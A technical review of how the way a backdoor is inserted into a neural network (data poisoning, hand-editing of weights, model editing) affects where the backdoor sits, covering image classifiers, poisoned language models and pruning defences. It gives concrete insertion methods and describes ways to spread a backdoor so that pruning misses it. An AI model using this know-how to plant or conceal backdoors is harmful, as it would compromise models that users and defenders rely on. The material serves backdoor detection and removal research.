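# How the way a backdoor is inserted shapes how localized it is

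## What a backdoor is and what it means for one to be localized

A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a neural network give an output chosen by an attacker when the input contains a particular pattern, and behave normally otherwise. The pattern is called the trigger, and it can be a sticker in a photograph or a phrase in a prompt. Researchers have studied the internals of backdoored networks since 2017, and many report that the rule sits in a small part of the network, such as a few neurons, one layer, or a handful of attention heads (the parts of a language model that carry information from one word to another). This localization may reflect how networks learn, or only how someone inserted the backdoor. Distinguishing the two requires care with the word "localized", which refers to several different measurements.

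### An image example and a text example

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, trained a detector of US traffic signs to classify stop signs as speed-limit signs whenever they had a yellow square on them about the size of a Post-it note. On ordinary images the detector averaged 89.3% accuracy, compared with 90.0% for one trained without the backdoor. When the yellow square was added, it classified 90.3% of stop signs as speed-limit signs. They also photographed a real stop sign with a Post-it stuck on it, and the detector classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

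These figures illustrate the two standard measures. Clean accuracy is accuracy on inputs without the trigger. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that get the attacker's output. For images, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021), in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, write the triggered version of an image $x$ as

$$x' = (1-m)\,x + m\,\Delta$$

where $\Delta$ is the trigger pattern and the mask $m$ is 1 at the pixels that the pattern covers and 0 elsewhere. The attack success rate of a network $f$, written $\mathrm{ASR}(f)$ below, is then the fraction of test images for which $f(x')$ equals the attacker's target class. Careful experimenters leave out images that already belong to the target class, since the network would give them that label anyway.

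In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) resumed training Pythia, an open language model with 6.9 billion parameters, with examples in which English text switches to German after a trigger. Generated text has no correct label, so they redefined clean accuracy as the share of untriggered generations that stay in the same language, and attack success rate as the share of triggered generations that switch. They also tested phrases that resemble the trigger, to see whether only the exact trigger caused the switch. High clean accuracy in this sense shows only that the model rarely switches languages without the trigger, so the model could still be damaged in other ways.

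### How data poisoning works

Both examples come from data poisoning, in which the attacker adds training examples that pair the trigger with the chosen output, and the model learns the backdoor through ordinary training. In a simple version from *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), the attacker puts a 3×3 white square in the bottom-right corner of 5%, 10% or 20% of the training images and relabels them all as class 0.

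Training adjusts the weights to make the total error over the whole dataset small. The altered images show ordinary objects with the wrong label, and the only thing they have in common is the white square, so a network can lower its error on them by responding to the square. Most of the images are unaltered, and any change that spoiled normal behaviour would raise the error on those. The backdoor is the rule that keeps the error low on both groups, which is to give the wrong label when the square is present and classify normally otherwise.

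An attacker needs little poisoned data to insert a backdoor. Souly and colleagues trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, with a backdoor that made them write gibberish after a trigger. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough, though they made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. A hundred documents were too few.

In this procedure, the attacker controls the training data, but the optimizer determines which weights hold the rule and therefore how localized the backdoor is.

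### Four ways to insert a backdoor

Poisoned training is the most common way to insert a backdoor, but there are others. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), which concludes a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, sorts attacks by whether they enter through the training data, the weights, or the network's architecture. Architecture backdoors change the network's design, which a buyer can inspect, and fall outside the question of which weights hold a rule, leaving four methods to consider.

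In poisoned training, the attacker changes the data and ordinary training sets the weights. In hand editing, the attacker directly changes selected weights of a trained network, as Hong and colleagues did with image classifiers. In subnetwork injection, the attacker places a small trigger-detecting network inside or beside the original one. This is called subnet replacement when it overwrites part of the original network. In model editing, an algorithm computes a targeted change to a few weight matrices so that a language model gives a new output for a chosen input, as in the BadEdit attack.

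All but the first of these ideas took time to be put into practice, though Gu and colleagues had already considered two of them. Their threat model allowed an attacker to set weights by hand, and they sketched a separate trigger-detecting network but set it aside because the customer normally fixes the architecture. Hong and colleagues later argued that poisoning is only one way to insert a backdoor, and that existing defences had implicitly assumed it. *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (2026) also distinguishes attacks that manipulate training from attacks that write into an already trained model, and uses general-purpose language models to carry out the second kind.

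### Four meanings of "localized"

The footprint is the set of weights that insertion changed. If $\theta^0$ are the weights before insertion and $\theta$ the weights after, the footprint in layer $l$, as a share of that layer's $n_l$ weights, is

$$\mathrm{Footprint}_l = \frac{\#\{\,i \in l : \theta_i \neq \theta_i^0\,\}}{n_l}$$

Adding up the number of changed weights in each layer gives the total, and the layers with a non-zero count contain the changes. The changed share can be tiny, even when the edit affects a model's behavior. In *Autonomous Parameter Surgery* (2026), Takehi and colleagues report fixing repetitive reasoning loops in a small language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, by editing 0.016% of its weights, though this was a harmless repair rather than a backdoor.

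The footprint is much less useful for trained backdoors. Further training changes almost every weight, so the count is near 100% in every layer and the size of the changes is a better guide. A network that learned its backdoor while training from scratch has no earlier version to subtract. Reese and colleagues found that models fine-tuned from one known source drifted little from it, and a detector could probe the difference for odd behaviour, but models trained from different random starting points had nothing to be compared with.

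A second measurement looks at activity. The usual unit for it is a neuron, meaning a hidden unit or, in an image network, a channel (the output of one filter applied across the picture). Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, define the trigger-activated change of neuron $k$ as

$$\mathrm{TAC}_k = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \lVert a_k(x) - a_k(x') \rVert_2$$

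where $a_k(x)$ is the neuron's output on input $x$, $x'$ is the same input with the trigger, and $D$ is a set of test inputs. In an image classifier poisoned with a fixed trigger, they found that some layers contained a few channels with far higher values than the rest. Such channels are suspects and no more than that. A neuron can respond strongly to a yellow square while later layers ignore it, and an honest network may well have a neuron for yellow squares too.

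Necessity is a matter of what happens when a component goes away. Ablation means switching off a component, or replacing its output with an average, to see what changes. For a set of components $C$,

$$\mathrm{Necessity}(C) = \mathrm{ASR}(f) - \mathrm{ASR}(f_{-C})$$

where $f_{-C}$ is the network with $C$ ablated. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, slightly prefer the average to zero, on the grounds that an output of zero has no special meaning inside a network. Pruning is the permanent version, often a defence against backdoors; Zheng and colleagues write it as multiplying a channel's weights by a mask of zeros. A fall in attack success only counts if clean accuracy holds up. Ablating an entire early layer will stop nearly any backdoor, along with everything else the network does.

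Sufficiency runs the other way. Let $g$ be a clean network of the same shape, and $g_{+C}$ the same network after someone copies the components $C$ into it from the backdoored one:

$$\mathrm{Sufficiency}(C) = \mathrm{ASR}(g_{+C}) - \mathrm{ASR}(g)$$

A value near 1 means that $C$ carries the whole backdoor. The test works best when the two networks share an origin, because neurons in the same position may do different jobs in networks trained from different random starts. Heimersheim and Nanda use a related test within a single model, called denoising, in which they copy activations from a run that shows a behaviour into a run that doesn't and see whether the behaviour returns. They caution that activations copied from a late layer already reflect what the earlier layers computed, so a late component can look sufficient when it depends on several others. Copying weights has the opposite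 problem, since a late component moved into a clean network may fail only because the earlier layers don't supply the input it needs.

A backdoor's causal location is the set of components that pass a necessity or a sufficiency test. It can differ from the footprint, because an edit may change weights that the backdoor doesn't depend on, and the backdoor may rely on neurons that the edit didn't change.

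### Two neurons, two verdicts

Even the causal tests can disagree. For example, suppose the model produces the attacker's output when that output receives a push of at least 5, and only triggered inputs produce any push.

In these networks, a push of 6 is enough for the attack to work and a push of 3 is not. In one network, two neurons each add 6, so the attack still works after either is ablated, and copying either into a clean network transfers the backdoor. In another, two neurons each add 3, so ablating either one stops the attack, and neither has any effect on its own in a clean network. The table also includes a network whose rule is spread out, with a hundred neurons adding 0.12 each.

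| Attack success rate | Two neurons, 6 each | Two neurons, 3 each | 100 neurons, 0.12 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing ablated | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Any one neuron ablated | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Two neurons ablated | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| One neuron copied to a clean network | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Two neurons copied to a clean network | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The 6-and-6 and 3-and-3 backdoors each occupy exactly two neurons, but a researcher who ablates neurons one at a time would call only the 3-and-3 backdoor localized, because no single neuron seems to matter in the 6-and-6 backdoor. This method also gives the 6-and-6 backdoor the same result as the hundred-neuron one, which keeps working until 59 neurons are ablated.

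The 6-and-6 pair is an OR gate (either input is enough) and the 3-and-3 pair is an AND gate (both must be present). Heimersheim and Nanda work through the same two cases. Removal-style tests find every part of an AND gate but miss the inputs of an OR gate, and denoising does the reverse. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove this in general form in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, and *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) relies on the same result. Their remedy is to run both tests and compare the results. A component that only removal finds belongs to an AND gate, one that only denoising finds belongs to an OR gate, and one that both find contributes additively.

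Testing combinations directly would also work in principle, but the number of combinations grows very fast. A layer of 512 neurons has 130,816 pairs alone. Automated searches can miss combinations too. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) built a tiny transformer in which two attention heads feed an OR gate, and none of its three search methods recovered both heads.

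Both patterns occur outside toy networks. Language models have backup heads that partly take over when researchers ablate the usual ones. They recovered about 70% of the lost effect in one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, so ablation tends to understate the original heads' effect rather than hide it. As an example of an AND gate, *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses* (Veldanda and Garg, 2020) describes an image classifier trained with a backdoor that needs both a yellow triangle and a red square. The scanner ABS, which searches for a single neuron that can force the target class by itself, failed on this backdoor.

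### Learned location or imposed location

A finding about where a backdoor sits reflects learning if it survives a change of insertion method or appears in training that left the location free, but it reflects insertion if the method fixed the location in advance. For example, when an attacker picks three neurons, writes a rule into them and then shows that ablating them stops the attack, the result confirms that the edit worked but doesn't show where a network would have learned the rule on its own.

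Evidence about where a backdoor sits is stronger when the result holds across insertion methods than when it comes from one method that left the location free, because the details of training can still affect the result. Veldanda and Garg found that pruning removed a backdoor triggered by sunglasses from one face-recognition network but not from a second with the same trigger, which they had trained with different settings, such as the learning rate. In the second network, the backdoor neurons also responded to ordinary faces. Studying only the first network would have suggested that poisoning gives a backdoor its own separate neurons.

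The layout of the poisoned examples can also affect how well a backdoor can be detected inside a model. In the TrojAI programme, Reese and colleagues examined 40 language models with backdoors learned from poisoned text. At each layer they fitted a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal state, to tell whether the backdoor was active. In almost all cases the probes stopped improving after the fourth of 32 layers. Nobody had chosen a layer in advance, so this is a finding about learning. Accuracy depended heavily on the layout of the poisoned text. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best probes averaged 0.998 when the attacker's phrase came straight after the trigger in training, and 0.865 when it could come anywhere later. A probe shows that the information is present at a layer, but not that the backdoor needs that layer.

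## Image classifiers that learned a backdoor from poisoned data

Most of the evidence that backdoors are localized comes from image classifiers trained on poisoned data. No one chooses which weights will encode the backdoor, so any localization results from training. Most of the experiments use ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training photographs of 32×32 pixels in ten classes. This makes the studies easy to compare, but even a finding repeated in many papers may hold only for that combination.

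### Dormant neurons

The first claim about where the backdoor is located came from fine-pruning, a defence that Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg proposed in 2018. They observed that clean and triggered images activate different neurons. The defender therefore runs clean images through the network, removes the neurons that stay inactive, and briefly retrains the rest on clean data. If the backdoor is in neurons that clean images don't activate, pruning removes it with little loss of accuracy on those images. The ABS scanner, published a year later, relies on the stronger assumption that a single neuron can carry the backdoor.

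Veldanda and Garg tried fine-pruning on nine backdoored networks, and it brought the attack success rate below 20% in only one. One of the nine was a face-recognition network with three triggers, each with its own target class. Fine-pruning cut the success rate of the sunglasses trigger from 100% to 0%, but left the lipstick trigger at 52% and the coloured-eyebrow trigger at 82%. In another network, where sunglasses were the only trigger, the success rate was still 96% after fine-pruning, so learned backdoors do not always depend on neurons that are inactive on clean inputs.

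### Sensitive channels

Zheng and colleagues looked for sensitivity instead of dormancy. A small trigger has to change the network's answer, so some channels must react to it out of proportion to its size. A channel's Lipschitz constant, $L_k$, measures the strongest such reaction. It is the largest possible ratio between the change in the channel's output and the change in the image. Combining this with the definition of trigger-activated change gives

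$$\mathrm{TAC}_k \le L_k \cdot \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \lVert x - x' \rVert_2$$

The sum is the average size of the trigger, so a faint trigger can change a channel's activation a lot only if $L_k$ is large. A large $L_k$ doesn't necessarily mean the trigger has a large effect, because the channel may be very sensitive to a pattern unrelated to the trigger.

Computing $L_k$ exactly is hard, but the weights give an upper bound on it. For channel $k$ in layer $l$,

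$$L_k^{(l)} \le \lVert w_k^{(l)} \rVert_2 \prod_{i=1}^{l-1} \sigma(W^{(i)})$$

where $w_k^{(l)}$ are the channel's own weights, $W^{(i)}$ is the weight matrix of an earlier layer, and $\sigma$ is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. All channels in a layer share the product, so comparing them only requires their own weights. Zheng and colleagues plotted this bound against the trigger-activated change in a ResNet-18 with a BadNets backdoor. They report a strong correlation, without a coefficient, and the channels that reacted most to the trigger mostly had abnormally high bounds.

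Channel-Lipschitz pruning removes every channel whose Lipschitz bound is more than $u$ standard deviations above the average for its layer. It needs no images. Against seven attacks on CIFAR-10, it reduced the average attack success rate from 98.7% to 2.8%, while clean accuracy fell from 94.0% to 93.4%. Fine-pruning reduced the average success rate of the same attacks to 39.3%. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, channel-Lipschitz pruning reduced the average attack success rate from 97.5% to 1.9%.

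The pruning rule also limits how many channels it can remove. By Cantelli's inequality, at most $1/(1+u^2)$ of any set of numbers can lie $u$ or more standard deviations above their average. Zheng and colleagues used $u=3$ on CIFAR-10, which allows at most 51 of the 512 channels in ResNet-18's widest layers to be removed. For VGG-16, another convolutional network, the best value was about 9, which allows at most 6 of 512. A backdoor that stops working after this pruning therefore depended on a small minority of the channels in each layer.

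Two later papers, *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (Xu and Koffas, 2025) and *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues, 2025), report weaker results from the same defences against BadNets on ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10. The table gives the attack success rate, with clean accuracy in brackets.

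| Experiment | No defence | Fine-pruning | Channel-Lipschitz pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | 100% (93.9%) | 3.0% (92.2%) | 1.4% (93.5%) |
| Xu and Koffas | 100% (93.1%) | 71.7% (92.4%) | 49.0% (89.0%) |
| Iwahana and colleagues | 100% (93.8%) | 100% (93.7%) | 33.1% (91.3%) |

Fine-pruning removed almost all of the backdoor in one experiment and none of it in another, even though the attack, architecture and dataset are the same in each row. Differences in the poisoned data don't fully explain this, since Zheng et al. and Iwahana et al. both poisoned 10% of the images and trained with the same initial learning rate. However, Zheng et al. tuned fine-pruning for each attack. A failed defence is also weak evidence that a backdoor is spread out, because the defender may have pruned the wrong neurons.

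### Prominent neurons in twelve attacks

Xu and Koffas avoided that problem by using the trigger to find the neurons. They compared twelve attacks, most of which differ from BadNets in how the trigger looks or how the attacker trains the network.

In six of the attacks, the attacker only supplies training data. BadNets adds a small patch, Blend mixes a faint pattern into the whole image, and AdvDoor adds a perturbation computed to push images towards the target class. LC and Narcissus alter only images that already belong to the target class, so every label stays correct. Adap-blend includes some triggered images with their true labels.

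In another five attacks, the attacker also controls training. WaNet warps the image slightly, IAD gives each image a different trigger, Bpp makes changes too small to notice, SSDT responds only to images from chosen classes, and DFST applies a filter to the whole image. In the twelfth attack, DFBA, the attacker writes a path of one neuron per layer directly into a finished network, without any training on poisoned data.

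Xu and Koffas measured the trigger-activated change of 512 neurons, the width of ResNet-18's last stage. The values were much higher in backdoored networks than in clean ones, and a few neurons stood out from the rest. Xu and Koffas then set the weights of neurons above a cut-off to zero, trying different cut-offs. For each of the ten attacks tested, some cut-off gave a low attack success rate with high clean accuracy. This necessity test shows that the network could lose the neurons the backdoor needed without much harm to ordinary classification. It is weaker evidence of how few neurons need to be removed, because they varied the cut-off rather than the number of neurons.

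Repairing a BadNets network with FT-SAM, a form of retraining that shrinks unusually large weights, changed a few neurons a great deal and the rest only a little. This is another sign that the backdoor is concentrated.

A real defender doesn't know the trigger and has to guess which neurons to remove. Xu and Koffas tested four pruning defences that do this: fine-pruning, channel-Lipschitz pruning, one that looks for neurons sensitive to disturbed weights, and one that looks for neurons sensitive to unlearning on clean data. The table lists attack success rates on CIFAR-10 after pruning, averaged over the four defences. Before pruning, the attacks succeeded 90% to 100% of the time.

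| Attack | What the attacker controls | Success rate after pruning |
|---|---|---|
| IAD | Data and training | 0.8% |
| SSDT | Data and training | 1.5% |
| WaNet | Data and training | 2.6% |
| DFBA | Weights | 5.0% |
| Bpp | Data and training | 7.4% |
| DFST | Data and training | 28.4% |
| BadNets | Data only | 33.9% |
| LC | Data only | 38.0% |
| Blend | Data only | 39.7% |
| AdvDoor | Data only | 44.6% |
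| Adap-blend | Data only | 66.1% |
| Narcissus | Data only | 84.5% |

Every attack in which the attacker controlled training or weights was easier to prune than every attack that used only poisoned data. The six data-only attacks average 51%, and the other six average 8%. Xu and Koffas don't draw this comparison, but it matters here because learning alone determines where the backdoor ends up when the attacker only poisons data. The clearest examples of neurons that a defender can find and remove come from attacks that did more than poison the data.

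Part of the pattern may have a different cause. Xu and Koffas conjecture that an invisible trigger changes the image so little that the network needs stronger internal features to react to it, which makes those features easier to find. Faintness can't be the whole explanation, because AdvDoor and Narcissus also use faint triggers and were among the hardest to prune. But both build their triggers from features of the target class, which the network already uses for ordinary images.

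The results also depend on the network. Channel-Lipschitz pruning brought the attack success rates of WaNet and IAD below 3% on ResNet-18. On InceptionNeXt, a newer convolutional architecture, tested on a 200-class subset of ImageNet, it left them at 99.8% and 84.5%. Zheng and colleagues had already found that the right pruning cut-off varies between architectures, so the backdoors may be just as concentrated in InceptionNeXt as in ResNet-18, and the cut-off may have been poorly chosen.

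Xu and Koffas also built Grond, an attack that spreads a backdoor over so many neurons that pruning the most reactive ones damages clean accuracy. This shows that a network can hold a backdoor without concentrating it in a few neurons.

### How well defences find the prominent neurons

Iwahana and colleagues argue that pruning defences fail because they score neurons by proxies, such as inactivity on clean images or large weights, that often agree poorly with the trigger-activated change. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, five defences that try to identify backdoor neurons left average attack success rates between 19.6% and 62.7% across six attacks. On the deeper ResNet-50, channel-Lipschitz pruning brought the average down to 9.8%, but clean accuracy fell from 92.2% to 50.4%, so it must have removed many neurons the network needed for ordinary images.

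Their own method estimates the trigger's effect without the trigger. It works on the layer just before the classifier, where each image $x_i$ is a vector $\hat{x}_i$ and each class $j$ has a weight vector $w_j$. For each class $k$, they compute the shortest vector $s_k$ that moves every clean image into that class:

$$\min_{s_k} \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert s_k \rVert_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad (w_k - w_j)^\top(\hat{x}_i + s_k) \ge 0 \ \text{ for all } i \text{ and all } j \ne k$$

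The trigger similarly shifts nearly every image into the attacker's class with a small change. For that class, the computed shift closely matched, neuron by neuron, the change caused by the real trigger. This is useful independent evidence because the calculation uses only clean images and does not favour solutions with few neurons.

Iwahana and colleagues then retrained the network to classify images correctly even after the shift. This reduced the average success rate to 2.4%, with clean accuracy at 92.2%. Retraining worked better than pruning the neurons they had identified from the shift, so knowing which neurons react to the trigger doesn't guarantee that deleting them is the best way to remove the backdoor. Xu and Koffas conjecture that retraining defences beat pruning because they can adjust every neuron, while pruning changes only a few.

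### Backdoor-critical layers

Swapping whole layers between a clean and a backdoored network directly tests whether particular layers are necessary and sufficient for the backdoor. Zhuang, Yu and colleagues (2023) did this in *Backdoor Federated Learning by Poisoning Backdoor-Critical Layers*, a study of federated learning, in which many participants train copies of a shared model and a server combines them. The researchers trained a network on clean data until it converged, then trained a copy of it further on poisoned data before swapping layers between the two.

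1. Replace one layer of the backdoored network with the same layer from the clean network and record how far the attack success rate falls. Repeat for every layer.
2. Rank the layers by the size of the fall.
3. Copy layers from the backdoored network into the clean one in that order, until the clean network reaches 95% of the backdoored network's success rate.

The copied layers are the backdoor-critical layers. The two networks share an origin, which suits this kind of test. The ranking is the weak point because replacing one layer at a time misses OR gates. If two layers each carry the whole backdoor, both would rank low, and the final set could then include layers that the backdoor doesn't need.

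In their smallest network, a convolutional classifier for pictures of clothing, copying only the first fully connected layer into the clean network transferred the backdoor, and replacing any other layer of the backdoored network left it intact. The layer sizes they list imply that the first fully connected layer holds over 98% of the network's weights, so the result shows little about how many weights the backdoor needs, though it does rule out the convolutional filters as its location.

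ResNet-18 is a better test because its weights are spread over many layers. Zhuang and colleagues count each array of weights or biases as a layer, which gives 62 layers, 41 of them weights. For triggers with a fixed pattern, about 9% of the layers were critical. These always included the final linear layer, which has only 5,120 of the network's roughly 11 million weights, but that layer was never sufficient by itself.

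The set of critical layers depended on the trigger, and differed somewhat between a square, an apple and a watermark. With dynamic triggers, which vary from image to image, 17 layers (41%) were critical. With a trigger that applied a photo filter, only three convolutional layers (7%) were critical, and the final linear layer was no longer among them. Moving the trigger to another part of the image did not change the critical layers in the small clothing classifier, and repeating the analysis on ResNet-18 with different starting weights gave much the same layers.

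Across architectures, critical layers were mostly weights in the deeper part of the network. In DenseNet, EffNet and ResNet, they were mainly convolutional layers plus one fully connected layer. Switching the dataset from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 also changed which layers were critical, though they remained a minority. Zhuang and colleagues conclude that which layers are critical depends heavily on the specific case.

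The number of layers a backdoor occupies also depends partly on the learning rate and the length of training. With the same trigger and architecture, ResNet-18 had four or five critical layers at a learning rate of 0.1, however long the poisoned training lasted. At 0.01, it had seven after 20 passes through the data and ten after 50.

Where the backdoor forms may also depend on whether the network is already trained. Zhuang and colleagues always added the backdoor to a network that could already classify images. Its early layers had learned to detect edges and textures, so further training could build a trigger detector from those features by changing mostly the later layers. A network trained on poisoned images from the start begins without these features. The experiments don't include that case, so the backdoor may be concentrated in deep layers because it was added late.

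In another experiment, a poisoned participant in federated training contributed only selected layers. When these were the critical layers, the backdoor's success rate was 84% in VGG-19 and 90% in ResNet-18. With the same number of randomly chosen non-critical layers, it was 3% in VGG-19 but 46% in ResNet-18. The server accepted nearly all contributions in both cases. So the backdoor is easiest to insert in ResNet-18's critical layers, but other layers can carry a good part of it when training favours them.

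### The shortcut explanation

The usual explanation for concentration is that the trigger is a shortcut. Images within an ordinary class vary a great deal, so a network needs many features to tell cats from dogs. The trigger looks the same every time and always comes with the same label, so a network can learn this link quickly and almost separately from its main task, and a few neurons should be enough to encode it.

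Xu and Koffas describe two training-time defences that depend on parts of this explanation. In one, anti-backdoor learning, a defender picks out the poisoned images early in training by their low error, because the error on poisoned images falls much faster than the error on clean ones.

In the second defence, which Xu and Koffas call CT, the defender mixes the poisoned dataset with clean images that have random labels. This disrupts the link between ordinary features and classes, but the extra images contain no trigger, so the link between trigger and target survives. If the resulting network still predicts a training image's label in the dataset, that image is probably poisoned. With BadNets at a poisoning rate of 5%, CT found all 2,500 poisoned images and wrongly flagged 1,568 of the 47,500 clean ones. At 0.5%, it found all 250 and wrongly flagged five clean images. A network can evidently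 learn the BadNets rule independently of its main task, even when training on that task is disrupted.

Iwahana and colleagues found that in networks trained on poisoned data, an unusually short shift is enough to move every image into the attacker's class. In each of their six attacks on CIFAR-10, this shift was 2.4 to 2.9 standard deviations shorter than the average over classes. In a clean network, the shortest shift for any class was only 1.5 standard deviations below the average.

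These results support the idea of a shortcut but don't show that it must use few neurons. A hundred neurons could each learn a weak response to the trigger, and training could still finish quickly. To explain why the shortcut would use few neurons, Zheng and colleagues, along with Xu and Koffas, argue that a small trigger has to outweigh everything else in the image, which pushes up the weights of the neurons that detect it. But that argument is about the strength of the combined response, which many neurons could share.

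If the explanation is right, a backdoor should be less concentrated when its trigger is a worse shortcut, and some evidence fits this. Adap-blend weakens the link between trigger and target label by giving some triggered images their true labels, and its average success rate after pruning was 66%. Adap-patch, a related attack, was also harder to separate from the main task: CT found only 160 of its 250 poisoned images at the 0.5% poisoning rate. Narcissus, whose trigger shares features with the target class, still had an 84.5% success rate after pruning. The dynamic triggers that Zhuang and colleagues tested needed more than four times as many layers as a fixed pattern.

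Other evidence conflicts with the idea that easily learned backdoors are more localized. IAD varies its trigger from image to image and WaNet's warping has no fixed pattern of pixels, so both should be harder to learn than a fixed patch. Yet pruning nearly eliminated them, while BadNets, which uses such a patch, kept a third of its success rate. Either the attacker's extra control over training concentrated the IAD and WaNet backdoors, or ease of learning predicts how many layers a backdoor occupies better than how many neurons. Training the same trigger with and without the extra control would show which explanation is right, but none of these studies did so.

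Zhuang and colleagues contrast backdoors with memorization, citing a 2023 study by Maini and colleagues that used a similar layer-swapping method and found that the learning of mislabelled training images was not tied to particular layers. They suggest that a backdoor requires the network to link one pattern to one label, while each hard or mislabelled image needs its own adjustment. If so, the backdoor is concentrated because of what the poisoned examples have in common, since mislabelled images also enter through the training data.

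The attacker also chooses the rule that activates the backdoor, which can require more than one feature. Veldanda and Garg used a trigger that required both a yellow triangle and a red square. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was 99.9%. Fine-pruning lowered it only to 99.6% and slightly raised clean accuracy. Veldanda and Garg interpret this as a case in which several neurons must be active together, but they infer it from the failure of ABS and don't examine the neurons.

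The inference is reasonable but not certain. A network could combine the two shapes in one late-layer neuron that forces the target class on its own, as ABS assumes, but training apparently didn't produce one. If the backdoor needed one neuron for yellow triangles and another for red squares, removing either would stop it. Because fine-pruning removes neurons that are quiet on clean images, its result here means the neurons this backdoor needed were probably active on ordinary photographs, where yellow and red objects are common.

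## Image classifiers whose weights were edited by hand

Hong and colleagues compared their hand-edited classifiers with poisoned networks of the same designs, trained on the same datasets. The two kinds of network behave similarly, so any difference in the backdoor's location should come from how it was inserted.

The experiments used handwritten digits (MNIST), photographs of house numbers (SVHN), CIFAR-10 and faces. The handcrafted backdoors succeeded at least 96% of the time and reduced clean accuracy by about three percentage points at most.

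### A path through spare neurons

The method relies on networks having more neurons than they need. Hong and colleagues could switch off about 90% of the filters in a convolutional network, one at a time, and lose less than 5% of its accuracy. Some of these spare neurons already respond slightly to whatever pattern the attacker picks as a trigger. The response has little effect in the clean network because later layers give it little weight. The attacker strengthens the response and connects it to the target class.

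In the fully connected layers, this takes four steps:

1. Ablate each neuron in turn, and keep as candidates those whose loss costs no accuracy.
2. Among the candidates, choose the neurons that already react most differently to clean and triggered images.
3. Strengthen the weights leading into the chosen neurons until the two reactions hardly overlap, and shift the neurons' bias (a constant added to their input) so that they stay near zero on clean images.
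4. In the last layer, strengthen the weights from the chosen neurons to the target class.

For step 2, the attacker measures how well a neuron separates the two kinds of image as

$$\mathrm{Sep}_k = 1 - \int \min\big(p_k(a),\, p'_k(a)\big)\, da$$

where $p_k$ and $p'_k$ are bell curves fitted to the neuron's activations on clean and triggered images. A value of 0 means the curves coincide, and 1 means they don't overlap. Step 3 continues until the value passes 0.99.

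In convolutional layers, the attacker instead overwrites a few spare filters with a copy of the trigger pattern, because a filter responds most strongly to image patches that resemble its own weights. The trigger then changes that layer's output in a characteristic way. The attacker copies the pattern of that change into filters of the next layer and repeats this up to the fully connected layers.

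### Who decides the width

Hong and colleagues chose 3% to 10% of the neurons in each fully connected layer to carry the backdoor, and typically one to three filters in the first convolutional layer. The backdoor path is therefore roughly 8 to 26 neurons wide in their fully connected SVHN network, which has 256 hidden neurons, and one to three neurons wide in the MNIST network, which has 32.

The share of weights that change is smaller still. If the attacker picks a fraction $p$ of the neurons in two neighbouring hidden layers and strengthens only the connections between them, then

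$$\mathrm{Footprint}_l = p \times p$$

which is between 0.09% and 1% of the layer's weights. When strengthening these connections doesn't separate the activations enough, the attackers also weaken the chosen neurons' connections to the rest of the previous layer, which raises the share to $p$.

The attacker chooses these widths, and the task doesn't require them. The DFBA attack that Xu and Koffas tested writes a path one neuron wide in every layer and also succeeds nearly every time. Ordinary training still has some influence, because it determines which neurons are spare and which of them react to the trigger.

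Whoever edits the weights also controls whether ablation can find the backdoor. Hong and colleagues show that a single neuron can act as a logic gate. With two inputs that are each 0 or 1, a neuron that computes $\max(0,\, x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ is an AND gate, and dropping the $-1$ makes it an OR gate. An attacker can therefore write either kind of rule, and ablating neurons one at a time would find only the AND version. Hong and colleagues don't report ablating their inserted neurons one by one, so the evidence on the backdoor's causal location comes from pruning.

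They also kept every changed weight within the layer's existing range. In the SVHN network with the largest share of edited weights, the weights were distributed much like those in a clean or a poisoned network. This qualifies the argument that a small trigger must push up the weights of the neurons that detect it, because a path can carry a strong enough signal without any single weight standing out. Many moderately large weights in one neuron could still give it an unusually high total.

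### Fine-pruning gives opposite results on two datasets

Hong and colleagues applied fine-pruning to the convolutional layers of both kinds of network. This method targets filters that are dormant on clean images. They pruned until clean accuracy had fallen by 5%, then measured the attack success rate again. The table shows the success rates before and after pruning.

| Dataset and trigger | Poisoned, before | Poisoned, after | Handcrafted, before | Handcrafted, after |
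|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, checkerboard | 96% | 69% | 100% | 96% |
| SVHN, random pattern | 98% | 80% | 99% | 89% |
| CIFAR-10, square | 99% | 95% | 99% | 90% |
| CIFAR-10, checkerboard | 98% | 93% | 97% | 84% |
| CIFAR-10, random pattern | 99% | 96% | 96% | 82% |
| CIFAR-10, watermark | 100% | 98% | 100% | 81% |

On SVHN the handcrafted backdoors survived pruning better than the poisoned ones. On CIFAR-10 the poisoned backdoors survived better with all four triggers.

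The two halves of the table differ in the attack procedure as well as the dataset. On SVHN, the attackers edited the convolutional filters and tested their edits against pruning as they went. If pruning removed a filter they had edited, they chose a different one and tried again, which is why the handcrafted filters survived.

On CIFAR-10, Hong and colleagues adjusted the trigger pattern until the existing convolutional filters reacted strongly to it, and then edited only the fully connected layers. They call this a meet-in-the-middle attack. The filters that respond to the trigger are therefore ones the network had learned for ordinary images, and nobody had checked whether pruning would remove them.

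In this version of the attack, the backdoor depends on convolutional filters that the attacker did not change. All the changed weights are in the fully connected layers, but pruning filters in the convolutional layers lowered the checkerboard trigger's success rate from 97% to 84%.

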